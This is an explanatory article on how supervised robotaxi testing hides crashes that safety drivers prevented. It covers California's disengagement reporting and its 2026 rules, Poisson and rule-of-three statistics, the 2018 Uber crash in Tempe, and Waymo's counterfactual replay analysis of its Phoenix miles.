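# What driverless robotaxis revealed about failures hidden in supervised testing

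## What did a safety driver do, and what did the test records leave out?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Passengers order one by phone, and once the service is fully developed, nobody sits behind the wheel. Two American companies appear most often in the public record on robotaxis: Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, formerly owned by General Motors. Both tested their cars on ordinary streets for years with an employee in the driver's seat before removing the employee.

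The automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all the driving within set places and conditions. Engineers call those limits the operational design domain. Waymo's domain in the Phoenix suburbs in 2019, for instance, took in roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, at any hour, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the car seeks a minimal risk condition, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

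A safety driver is a trained person in the car who watches the system and can take over. Waymo calls this person a "trained operator". Tesla has used "safety monitors", who sit in either front seat and may have fewer controls. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) says the operator does no navigating, path planning or steering, and concentrates on monitoring the system and being ready to take control. A disengagement is any switch from automated to human driving, whatever the reason. Only a tiny fraction of Waymo's disengagements were related to safety.

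In driverless operation, which Waymo calls "rider-only", nobody in the car can take over, but people still help remotely. California's rules distinguish a remote assistant, who gives the car information or a new goal, from a remote driver, who brakes and steers in real time. Remote assistants must be able to stop the car, but they mainly help with situations it cannot manage. A safety driver can act on a mistake that the car has not detected.

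### Permits and public records

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) describes the California DMV's three permit stages: testing with a safety driver who constantly monitors the car, testing with no driver aboard but with remote supervision, and commercial operation. A company that wants to carry the public also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission's "pilot" permits allow free rides and its "deployment" permits allow fares. Both types are available for service with or without a driver.

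California rewrote the DMV's part of its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says a company must test an ordinary car for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before it may apply for commercial service. Companies must also file a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk" and give the DMV wide discretion over what evidence is enough. An application for driverless testing must include the past year's supervised record: miles, system failures, collisions and hard braking. This sequence assumes that a regulator can learn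 something about how a car will perform without a safety driver from the miles it drove with one.

The usefulness of the test records depends on which events they count. Before the 2026 rewrite, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* gave a company testing in the state ten days to report any collision that damaged property or hurt or killed someone. Companies also had to report disengagements, in a narrower sense than Waymo's. The code's *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered only deactivations that followed a failure of the technology or that safe operation required. Chen and Shladover judged even this definition too loose to produce uniform reports. The DMV came to a similar view, complaining in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) of intensive overreporting of routine deactivations that had no bearing on safety. The 2026 rules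 replace the disengagement report with reports of system failures, hard braking and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in an active lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away.

Under the older rules, companies reported mileage, disengagements and crashes during testing, but once they held a DMV deployment permit they had to report only crashes. The DMV's mileage and disengagement figures therefore stopped when commercial service began. The utilities commission's quarterly reports, which include miles and collisions, provided some of the missing data.

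The federal record is broader because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and since amended, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles anywhere in the country. The reporting threshold is low, described by Waymo as any physical contact with actual or alleged damage, injury or death, whereas minor scrapes involving human drivers often go unrecorded. But the order doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so crash counts alone don't show how safe a fleet is. A hundred crashes could be a terrible record over one million miles or an excellent one over a hundred million.

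Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which totaled 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has said he hopes other companies will do the same. Most do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates except where California's filings supply the mileage.

### The crashes that did not happen

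A safety driver's job is to prevent crashes, so even a supervised record with complete counts and public mileage would omit the crashes the driver prevented. Statisticians use the term "censoring" when outcomes go missing from a record in a similar way. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that what happened to a car with an operator aboard may not be what would have happened to the same car alone.

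Some bookkeeping makes the problem exact. Call any touch between the car and a person, vehicle or object a contact event, however slight. Then, over the same miles:

contacts the car would have had alone = contacts observed + contacts averted by takeover − contacts caused by takeover

The observed count can also include contacts that the safety driver caused by grabbing the wheel and hitting something the car would have missed.

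A hypothetical fleet drives a million supervised miles and has 10 contacts. Its safety drivers averted 15 others, and one of the 10 happened only because a driver swerved. Without safety drivers, the cars would have had 10 + 15 − 1 = 24 contacts. A second fleet also has 10 contacts over a million miles, but its drivers averted only two and caused none, so its cars would have had 12 on their own. The two fleets would look equal in the crash reports, although the first system is twice as accident-prone as the second.

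Only the first term on the right appears in crash reports. The other two must be estimated, because they describe events that did not happen or would not have happened. The usual method is counterfactual simulation, a computer replay that estimates what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Waymo published such estimates in 2020 for its Phoenix miles. A count of disengagements is no substitute, since most takeovers do not prevent a contact. More alert safety drivers also prevent more contacts, which makes the crash record less informative about the car.

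The identity counts contacts but not their severity. If a safety driver brakes late and someone is bruised who would otherwise have been killed, the contact appears on both sides of the equation and the sum is still correct, but the record doesn't show that the driver prevented a death.

### Counting rare events

Crash counts also depend on chance. Crashes are rare, and a fleet with four in a year might have had two or eight with the same cars and slightly different luck. The standard way to model this variation is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. It lets us calculate a 95% interval for the underlying average from an observed count. If the true average were at the lower end, a count that high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time; if it were at the upper end, a count that low or lower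 would be equally rare.

| Events observed | 95% Poisson interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 |

Dividing both ends by the miles driven gives an interval for the rate. Waymo uses this exact Poisson method for its published crash rates.

When the count is zero there is a shortcut, the "rule of three". If the true rate is *r* events per mile, the chance of seeing none in *M* miles is *e* raised to the power −*rM*. That chance falls to 5% when *rM* is almost exactly 3. So after *M* miles with no event, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*M*. (The table has 3.7 for zero events because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail.)

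A company that completes California's 50,000-mile minimum without an injury crash has shown that its rate is probably below 3 in 50,000 miles, or 60 per million. Waymo puts the human average in its cities at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, after a correction for unreported crashes. The clean record therefore rules out only cars that are at least about sixteen times worse than people. Even a car ten times worse would have roughly a 15% chance of finishing with no injury crash. For crashes with serious injury or death, Waymo's human benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, and a company would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate is probably no higher. The state's minimum can reveal clumsy, frequent faults, but it is too short to measure injury rates with useful precision.

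Both tools assume a steady rate and independent events. Those assumptions fit poorly when companies change their software often and all their cars share the same bugs. Neither tool corrects for censoring. In the invented example, the fleet recorded 10 contacts, with an interval from 4.8 to 18.4, but the true figure for the cars alone was 24. More supervised miles would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

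### Tempe, March 2018

A safety driver does not catch everything. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash almost second by second. The facts below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

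The car was traveling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, its classification switched repeatedly among vehicle, bicycle and "other". At each switch the system discarded her previous locations, so it kept failing to detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. She was nowhere near a crosswalk, and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

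The car relied on its operator for emergency braking. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then waited one second before responding. Uber's engineers had built in this pause because they worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. The pause gave the computer time to check the danger or the operator time to take over, but no alarm told the operator that it had begun. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gentle slowdown.

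The safety driver's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before the collision and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 mph. In a later test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could make out a colleague dressed like the pedestrian from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

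The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, but it also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. Each car carried two people until the autumn of 2017, when Uber cut this to one so that it could run more cars. Uber checked the cabin video infrequently, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Volvo's automatic braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

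The number of crashes averted depends on operators doing a dull job well for hours, and the NTSB treats long lapses of attention as a typical effect of automation that mostly works. Before the crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one, the test car struck a bent bollard, and in another it struck a parked car after the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle. The identity subtracts that last crash if the car alone would have hit nothing. The remaining two incidents were vandalism. Nothing in that list pointed to a system that could lose track of a person crossing the road, although operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the fleet had driven this one route about 50,000 times. Operators may have been braking for the pedestrians, or the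 pedestrians may have waited, but a list of crashes cannot show which.

After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause, let the system keep an object's history when its label changed, and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the time of the original impact, and the car missed the woman. Uber could not simply have sent the car that crashed out without a driver, because it was designed to rely on one in emergencies. To remove the driver, Uber would have had to change how the car braked, and the earlier test miles would have come from a somewhat different machine.

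### Who took the driver out, and when

- **2015, Austin.** Waymo's project makes the first drive on public roads with no human available to take over, using an earlier vehicle than its later fleets.
- **2019–2020, Phoenix suburbs.** Waymo drives 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. In early 2020 its services there give 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5% to 10% have nobody behind the wheel.
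- **March 2022 to August 2023, San Francisco.** Chen and Shladover's data cover driverless passenger programmes by both Waymo and Cruise in these months. On 10 August 2023 the utilities commission approves further driverless commercial service, amid a local outcry over incidents with the cars.
- **October 2023, San Francisco.** A driverless Cruise car drags a pedestrian.
- **June 2026, five metropolitan areas.** Waymo's driverless total stands at 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.
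- **November 2026, California.** The DMV bars Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported. The ban followed incidents in which the robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

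## Did counts of human takeovers forecast how the cars would drive alone?

For years California's DMV published the number of disengagements each company reported and the miles its test cars had driven. News stories ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. By 2020 the companies themselves were questioning the value of these data, as Claims Journal (2020) reported, though the American public had no other standardized measure of the technology. In 2021, anyone who wanted to know which robotaxi was closer to being ready to drive without a safety driver would probably have started with miles per disengagement.

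### What counted as a disengagement

The California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as turning off the autonomous mode when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation "requires" the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a driverless car, turning it off counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it. For each disengagement, the company's yearly report gave the type of road, a plain description of the cause, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it.

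The word "requires" is open to interpretation. Suppose a safety driver brakes because a cyclist is drifting towards the car. If the car would have braked by itself half a second later, safe operation arguably did not require the takeover, and the company could leave it out of its count. The Robot Report observed that each company was left to decide for itself what counted as a disengagement. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called the count a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different things.

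Miles per disengagement can vary widely depending on which takeovers a company counts. Suppose a hypothetical fleet drives 100,000 miles and its safety drivers take over 500 times. In 440 cases, the shift has ended or the route needs changing. In 50, the driver felt uneasy and braked, but engineers later conclude that the car would have coped. In the other 10, the car would have failed. For the same driving, the company would report 10,000 miles per disengagement if it counted only those 10 cases, about 1,700 if it added the 50 in which the driver felt uneasy, and 200 if it counted every takeover.

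Even the California DMV did not describe its rule consistently. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rewrite, describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones, but the code's wording is much narrower. A cautious company could have read the rule as broadly as the agency did, while a competitor could have followed the text and reported far less.

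There is some evidence that the yearly counts were incomplete as well as padded. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) matched California's crash reports against the yearly disengagement reports and found that some disengagements companies had described in a crash report were missing from the yearly one. A takeover followed by a collision would seem the least likely kind to be left out, although a company might have omitted one because it judged the takeover to be only a precaution.

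### Waymo and Cruise before they went driverless

The driverless passenger record in San Francisco begins in March 2022, so only reports from earlier years could have forecast it. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, gave both companies' figures for 2020. Cruise's figures for 2019 and 2021 come from thevergetoday.pages.dev and techyes.pages.dev, and Waymo's earlier figures come from Robohub. Each reporting year ran from December to November.

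| Report | Company | Miles per reported disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Waymo | about 5,600 |
| 2018 | Waymo | about 11,000 |
| 2019 | Cruise | 12,221 |
| 2020 | Waymo | 29,945 |
| 2020 | Cruise | 28,520 |
| 2021 | Cruise | 42,202 |

In 2020, Cruise and Waymo had rates of human takeovers per mile within 5% of each other. Using a small sample, Chen and Shladover found that once both companies were carrying passengers in San Francisco without drivers, Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than the city's Uber drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often.

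The near tie in the 2020 figures did not predict that difference, and it may even have made Cruise look better than Waymo. Through 2019, Cruise did most of its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo did most of its own in suburban Santa Clara County. A reader who took the 2020 figures at face value and assumed the companies were still testing in the same places could reasonably have concluded that Cruise had the better system, because it was matching Waymo on harder streets.

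Chance also affects these figures, because good systems produce few disengagements. Cruise's 2021 figure is based on 20 disengagements. The 95% Poisson interval for that count is about 12 to 31, or roughly 27,000 to 69,000 miles per disengagement. Cruise's 2020 figure falls inside that range, so luck could account for much of the apparent improvement.

Cruise also reported 6,365 driverless miles for 2021, with no disengagements. By the rule of three, this shows only that the disengagement rate was probably below one per 2,100 miles. At the rate Cruise reported for its supervised cars, there was about an 86% chance of having no disengagements over that distance.

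Crash rates from the same period did differ between the companies. Between 2015 and 2019, Song and colleagues counted 63 crashes in Waymo's 4.1 million supervised miles in California and 95 in Cruise's 1.4 million, or 15 and 67 per million miles. They warned that these rates did not show the true performance of either system, because safety drivers had intervened. The companies also drove on different streets, which could explain a large part of the gap. The supervised crash rates put the two companies in the same order as their later driverless records, but this is weak evidence that the rates can forecast driverless performance, because two companies would fall in the same order half the time by chance.

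Changes in one company's figures over time are hardly easier to interpret. In February 2026 the DMV released reports for the year to November 2025, when test cars covered more than 9 million miles (California DMV, 2026). Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, highlighted a drop in miles per disengagement from 2,044 to 646 at Nuro, which develops automated driving systems. Nuro's disengagements rose from 103 to 244 over fewer miles, too large an increase to attribute to chance. But the totals don't show whether the cause was worse software, harder routes or more cautious safety drivers, and only worse software would suggest that the cars would drive worse alone.

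### From takeovers to crashes

Disengagement counts could be related to crashes even if they can't rank two companies. Several teams looked for a relationship in California's records, and Song and colleagues summarize their results. Favarò and colleagues found in 2017 that crashes rose with test mileage, and their 2018 study found that disengagements did too. The two totals would therefore tend to rise together even if takeovers were unrelated to danger. Using data from 2014 to 2017, Favarò and colleagues calculated that one disengagement in 178 led to a crash. Banerjee and colleagues, using reports from 2014 to 2016, put the share at 0.8% and found that 23% of crashes involved a disengagement.

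Song and colleagues studied a larger set of crashes, the 168 California reports from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself until the collision or until a disengagement shortly before it. From each written account they coded the order of events, such as "car stops" or "other vehicle changes lanes". There was no disengagement in 127 of the 168 crashes. In the most common pattern, which occurred in 68 cases, the test car stopped and another road user then hit it. A safety driver in a stationary car has little reason to take over and may have nowhere to go, so a count of takeovers contains almost no information about this kind of crash.

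The other 41 crashes involved a disengagement. Of these disengagements, 19 were precautions by the safety driver, 16 were prompted by another road user's recklessness, three followed an unwanted movement by the car, two were planned and one was an operator's error. Song and colleagues attributed none to a fault in perception, hardware or software. By contrast, in 2020 Boggs and colleagues attributed 89% of a sample of California's disengagements to problems with the system. The two teams used different categories, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most takeovers in the yearly reports were of a different kind from those just before a crash.

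Song's coding also gives a hint about the "contacts caused by takeover" term in the earlier identity. The test car struck something in only ten of the 168 crashes, and a disengagement came first in nine of those ten. In some of the nine, a person may have grabbed the wheel and hit a car or an object that the system would have avoided. In others, the system may have left the person with no good options. The coded sequences give the order of events but not what would have happened without the takeover.

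### Why 68% and 99.9% are both possible

Song and colleagues reported that 68% of disengagements were followed immediately by a collision. This figure does not support the interpretation in Chen and Shladover's review of the study, that in 68% of cases the car would have crashed if nobody had taken over. That interpretation also seems to contradict Waymo's estimate that more than 99.9% of all its disengagements would have led to no contact.

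The 68% is 28 of 41 disengagements, all taken from crash reports. The sample therefore excluded takeovers that prevented a crash, along with thousands of uneventful ones. Song and colleagues noted that none of the disengagements they studied had helped to avoid a collision. Their percentage describes timing, because the collision was the next event in 28 cases, while in the other 13 somebody still had time to do something first.

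Favarò's ratio shows roughly how much the selection matters. If one disengagement in 178 leads to a crash, 41 crashes with disengagements imply about 7,300 disengagements. The 28 immediate collisions would then be about 0.4% of those. The two studies cover different years, so this is only an illustration, but it removes most of the apparent conflict.

The remaining difference is that Song and colleagues counted actual collisions after a person took over, while Waymo's counterfactual simulations estimated how many collisions takeovers had prevented. Song's count included many collisions in which another vehicle ran into the test car. Waymo's estimate was a share of all disengagements, including routine ones. Even a very low percentage can represent a worrying number of prevented collisions if there are enough takeovers, so the number per mile is what matters for a driverless car.

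None of these studies tested whether disengagements forecast driverless performance. They all used crashes during supervised testing as the outcome, and their data ended in 2019 or earlier. A proper test would need records of both takeovers and driverless crashes from many companies, with the same definitions and similar streets.

### Better takeover data, or none?

The companies objected that the metric led to overreporting, and the California DMV later made the same complaint. TTNews' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reported that stakeholders asked for a narrower measure of system failures to avoid that burden while the DMV was rewriting its rules, and that the December 2025 draft dropped the yearly reports. In its final explanation, the DMV said that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

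Researchers had also criticized these reports but wanted a different remedy. Chen and Shladover worried that the loose definition missed some disengagements that mattered for safety. Song and colleagues urged state and federal agencies to make companies share detailed records of each disengagement and crash with safety researchers. With the positions and speeds of everyone involved, which a yearly total leaves out, outsiders could run their own simulations and estimate how many collisions the safety driver had prevented.

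The researchers have the better argument, because a takeover is the only moment when supervised testing shows where a person thought the car needed help, although the companies were right that a raw count is a poor measure. It also matters whether the person or the system started the handover. A system that hands over control has detected that something is wrong, and a driverless version could try to stop, but when a person takes over without an alert, the system may have missed the danger. People started 25% of the disengagements in Boggs's sample, and miles per disengagement counts these the same as the rest.

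### What California requires now

Companies with testing permits must file the monthly reports below instead of disengagement reports, starting 120 days after the 2026 rules take effect. These requirements come from the adopted text of the California DMV's Article 3.7.

| Report | What a company must count | Safety driver aboard | Driverless testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers in response to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably | Yes | No |
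| Immobilizations | Stops in an active lane that end with someone retrieving or driving the car | No | Yes |
| Hard braking | Sharp braking by the system on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | Yes | Yes |
| Mileage | Miles driven in autonomous mode | Yes | Yes |

Companies must now give California the full crash reports they file under the federal Standing General Order. If the federal government rescinds the order, California will keep applying the June 2025 version.

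The system-failure report is the closest successor to the old one. It closes one loophole by requiring companies to report every such failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can't leave out a takeover because a simulation predicted no crash. Companies must give the time, coordinates and cause of each failure, but they no longer have to state who started the takeover. The DMV can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a failure, but companies don't have to publish it and can ask to keep trade secrets confidential.

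The new definition still depends on judgement. A "malfunction" clearly includes a dead sensor, but it is less clear whether it includes a working system that makes a bad decision, such as driving into a closed lane. The definition also covers situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and the permitted causes include construction and the actions of other road users, so a company could read it broadly. But the DMV has said it wanted to exclude precautionary takeovers. On that reading, most of the 41 disengagements in Song's crashes would not count as system failures, although the crashes would still appear in the collision reports.

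California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company seeking permission for commercial driverless service to submit its test mileage, the past year's federal crash reports, and 12 months of hard braking and immobilization records, but not its system failures. For deployment, it requires system failures only for cars that still need a person ready to take over. The DMV does see system failures earlier, when a company applies to begin driverless testing.

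Hard braking is the most promising of the new measures for comparing a system with and without its safety driver, because the same definition applies to both. It counts each time the system brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 meters per second, or about 7 mph. The company must also report how the system classified what it was braking for, including "no recognized object", which should help to expose phantom hazards. Safety drivers can still distort the supervised count by braking first. The 35 mph threshold also excludes most of the streets where Waymo and Cruise first competed without drivers. Chen and Shladover point out that San Francisco's roads are mostly local, with limits of 25 mph or lower.

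## What did Waymo's supervised miles predict?

In October 2020 Waymo published an estimate of how many collisions its safety drivers had prevented, a figure California had never asked for. Schwall and colleagues, all Waymo employees, analyzed 6.1 million supervised miles that the company's Chrysler Pacifica minivans drove in the suburbs east of Phoenix in 2019. They also included the 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020.

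Waymo left out its supervised miles from 2020 because the pandemic had made traffic unrepresentative. It ended the driverless count in September 2020 to include its driverless vans' only collision there, which happened that month. That was candid, but a count that stops just after an event will overstate the rate. One collision in 65,000 miles is 15 per million, with a 95% Poisson interval from 0.4 to 86, so any forecast has to come from the supervised miles.

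### Replaying a takeover

At the moment a safety driver took over, the van had a record of its position, speed, acceleration and sensor data. Waymo fed that record into a simulator, where its driving software braked or steered the simulated van for a few seconds as if the driver had not taken over.

Each replay used the software version that had been running on the van that day. Waymo's engineers had since improved the software by studying these same takeovers, so replaying them with the newest version would not have been a fair test. The results therefore describe the software of 2019, not the software that was driving passengers when the paper came out.

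Next, the simulator checked whether the van's new path ever overlapped with the recorded path of another road user. An overlap only suggests a possible crash, because the other road user was reacting to what the van really did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a van that sees a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk and starts to slow, with another car behind it. The safety driver can tell that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the software slows the van a lot before moving on. The car behind still follows its recorded path without slowing, so it runs into the back of the simulated van, though a real driver would probably have braked.

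Where paths overlapped, Waymo therefore replaced the recorded movement with a model of how a person would respond. The modeled people react when something unexpected happens, such as the car ahead braking or someone emerging from behind an obstruction. They respond after a delay and can brake or swerve no harder than real people do. Waymo had separate models for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists, and calibrated them on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions.

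If the two still touched, Waymo estimated the severity from what the van collided with and the speed and angle of the impact. It used the severity classes of ISO 26262, an international safety standard for vehicle electronics. S0 means that no injury is expected. S1 means at least a 10% chance of at least a minor injury, and S2 and S3 cover more serious harm. Waymo also split S1 by whether the crash set off, or would have set off, an airbag in any vehicle involved.

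In the replays, 29 takeovers ended in a simulated contact. Waymo put the share of takeovers without one at more than 99.9%. If that figure refers to the same miles, there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. In California, Waymo reported one disengagement per 13,219 miles for 2019, according to VentureBeat. The roads differed, but California's narrower definition of a disengagement must explain most of this gap of about sixty times.

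### The 47 contacts

Waymo's vans hit something or were hit 20 times. The replays added 27 contacts that safety drivers had averted. The bookkeeping identity then subtracts contacts caused by takeovers, but Schwall and colleagues list none, so the total is 20 + 27 − 0 = 47.

The paper nonetheless reports 18 actual and 29 simulated outcomes. In two of the 20 physical contacts, the safety driver had taken over and the contact happened anyway, but the replay showed that it would have been somewhat worse without the takeover. Waymo classed those two by their simulated severity and counted them as simulated. The total is unaffected, but the labels are easy to misread. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Issues Self-Driving Car Incident Score Card for Phoenix Area* (2020) reported one minor incident per 339,000 miles, which is 6.1 million divided by 18, and said that safety drivers had avoided another 29.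 The vans actually had one contact per 305,000 miles, and the safety drivers avoided 27.

| Type of contact | Actual outcomes | Simulated outcomes | Airbag level, actual and simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Angled (crossing or turning) | 1 | 14 | 1 and 4 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the van | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
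| Head-on | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 | 3 and 5 |

Thirty of the 47 were S0, nine were S1 without an airbag and eight were S1 with one. None reached S2 or S3.

In 15 of the 16 rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the van from behind. In the other, which happened only in a simulated replay, the van hit a vehicle at 1 mph after its driver had swerved in front of the van and braked hard with nothing ahead. Ten of the 14 actual contacts happened at a relative speed below 6 mph. The driverless collision was among the harder impacts. The van was slowing gradually when a car hit it from behind, setting off the car's own airbags.

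The angled collisions were more dangerous. In 11 of the 15, the van was going straight and another driver failed to yield. Only one of these actually happened, when a driver ran a red light at 36 mph. In one replay, a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign and the van braked from 44 to 31 mph before they collided. In two others, vehicles pulled out of commercial driveways from behind something that blocked the van's view. In the worst of all 47 events, also a replay, an oncoming car turned left across the van's path. The van braked fully but slowed by only 12 mph before the impact, whose severity was close to the boundary between S1 and S2.

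The other four angled collisions are more informative about the software. Each time, the van was signaling and slowing for a right turn where one lane was splitting into two or two had just merged into one, and a car tried to squeeze past on the right. The safety driver took over. In the replay, the van turned into the passing car.

In most of the ten sideswipes, another driver changed lanes into the van, but in two the van moved over in front of another driver. One of those two drivers was going more than 30 mph over the limit, and the other had entered a left-turn lane before it officially began. In the head-on crash, someone driving the wrong way late at night hit the simulated van at 29 mph after it had stopped in its lane. Waymo modeled that driver as taking no evasive action because it assumed the person was badly impaired or tired.

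No van hit a pedestrian or cyclist, left the road, rolled over or hit a fixed object, in reality or in a replay. Among human drivers on comparable urban roads, these kinds of crash account for about 60% of fatal collisions. In three cases a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into the side of a van that had already stopped, and Schwall and colleagues concede that the van may have stopped in a way the person didn't expect.

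Those zeros are encouraging, but 6.1 million miles is too short a distance to rule out rare collisions. By the rule of three, having no fixed-object collisions over that distance means the rate was probably below about 0.5 per million miles. At that upper limit, a fleet that drove as far as Waymo's driverless cars had by June 2026 would have about 130 such collisions. Driverless Waymos did later hit fixed objects.

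### Which crashes the safety drivers prevented

The vans had 3.3 actual contacts per million miles. Including the contacts that safety drivers averted raises the rate to 7.7, so by Waymo's estimate the drivers prevented 57% of the contacts the vans would have had alone.

The prevented crashes also differed in kind from the ones that happened. Many of the crashes that happened were rear-end bumps, as in Song and colleagues' California data, and a safety driver can seldom prevent those. But an attentive person who sees a truck rolling too fast towards a stop sign has time to brake, and 14 of the 15 angled collisions are in the simulated column. Waymo moved two real contacts into that column, and the paper doesn't give their types, so between one and three angled collisions physically happened.

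On urban roads with limits up to 45 mph, rear-end crashes make up 34% of human drivers' collisions but only 5% of the fatal ones. Angled crashes make up 27% of collisions and 24% of fatal ones. In Waymo's data, angled crashes account for 11 of the 17 events with some expected risk of injury and five of the eight serious enough to trigger an airbag. Anyone who saw only the physical contacts would have concluded that the vans' main problem was other people lightly hitting them from behind.

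The table below converts the counts into predicted rates for the same software on the same streets without a safety driver. The intervals reflect chance variation in the counts but not errors in the simulation.

| Per million miles | Physical contacts only | Including averted contacts | 95% Poisson interval for the fuller count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 3.3 | 7.7 | 5.7 to 10.2 |
| Angled collisions | 0.2 to 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 to 4.1 |
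| Airbag-level collisions | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 to 2.6 |

The 65,000 driverless miles were too few to test these rates. The chance of at least one contact over that distance was about 39% at 7.7 contacts per million miles and about 19% at 3.3 per million. The single collision is consistent with either rate, so testing them required Waymo's later driverless mileage.

The forecast is weaker for severe crashes. Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles is too few for meaningful conclusions about how often S2 and S3 events occur. Observing none puts the rate below about 0.5 per million miles, a ceiling more than twice Waymo's later human benchmark for crashes with serious injury or death. The two measures are not identical, but a fleet with twice the human rate of such crashes could also have recorded none over that distance.

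### What a few seconds of simulation can miss

Each replay had one outcome, contact or no contact, because Waymo's models of human behavior were deterministic and always produced the same reaction to the same situation. Real drivers' reactions vary. Suppose that in ten replays the van slows sharply and the modeled driver behind stops just in time. If one in ten real drivers would have been looking at a phone and hit the van, the expected number of collisions is one, but the method counts zero. The method can also overcount. The wrong-way driver might have swerved at the last moment, avoiding one of the five simulated airbag crashes.

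Small errors of this kind could matter because there were so many takeovers. If one in a thousand of the 29,000 or more takeovers that ended without contact in the replays would really have led to one, safety drivers would have averted about 29 more contacts, roughly doubling their total. The true share may be far lower, since most takeovers were routine and many must have happened with nobody else nearby. Schwall and colleagues mention probabilities as a possible improvement, but they report no range for the total of 47, so readers can't tell how much it depends on the models. Outsiders also can't rerun the cases with a slower or more distracted driver behind the van, because the models are proprietary.

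Short replays can also miss failures that a safety driver prevents early. *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), a short essay, describes how people's actions, including "preemptive incident avoidance actions", filter a system's history. It warns that this history may under-represent failures that seldom appear when a person is present. Waymo's method removes much of this filter when the danger is a second or two away, but less of it when a safety driver acts early. For example, an operator might notice a confusing set of cones at the end of the block and take over well before the van gets there. A replay of a few seconds would end before the van reached the cones, and Waymo would count no contact, whatever the software would have done there.

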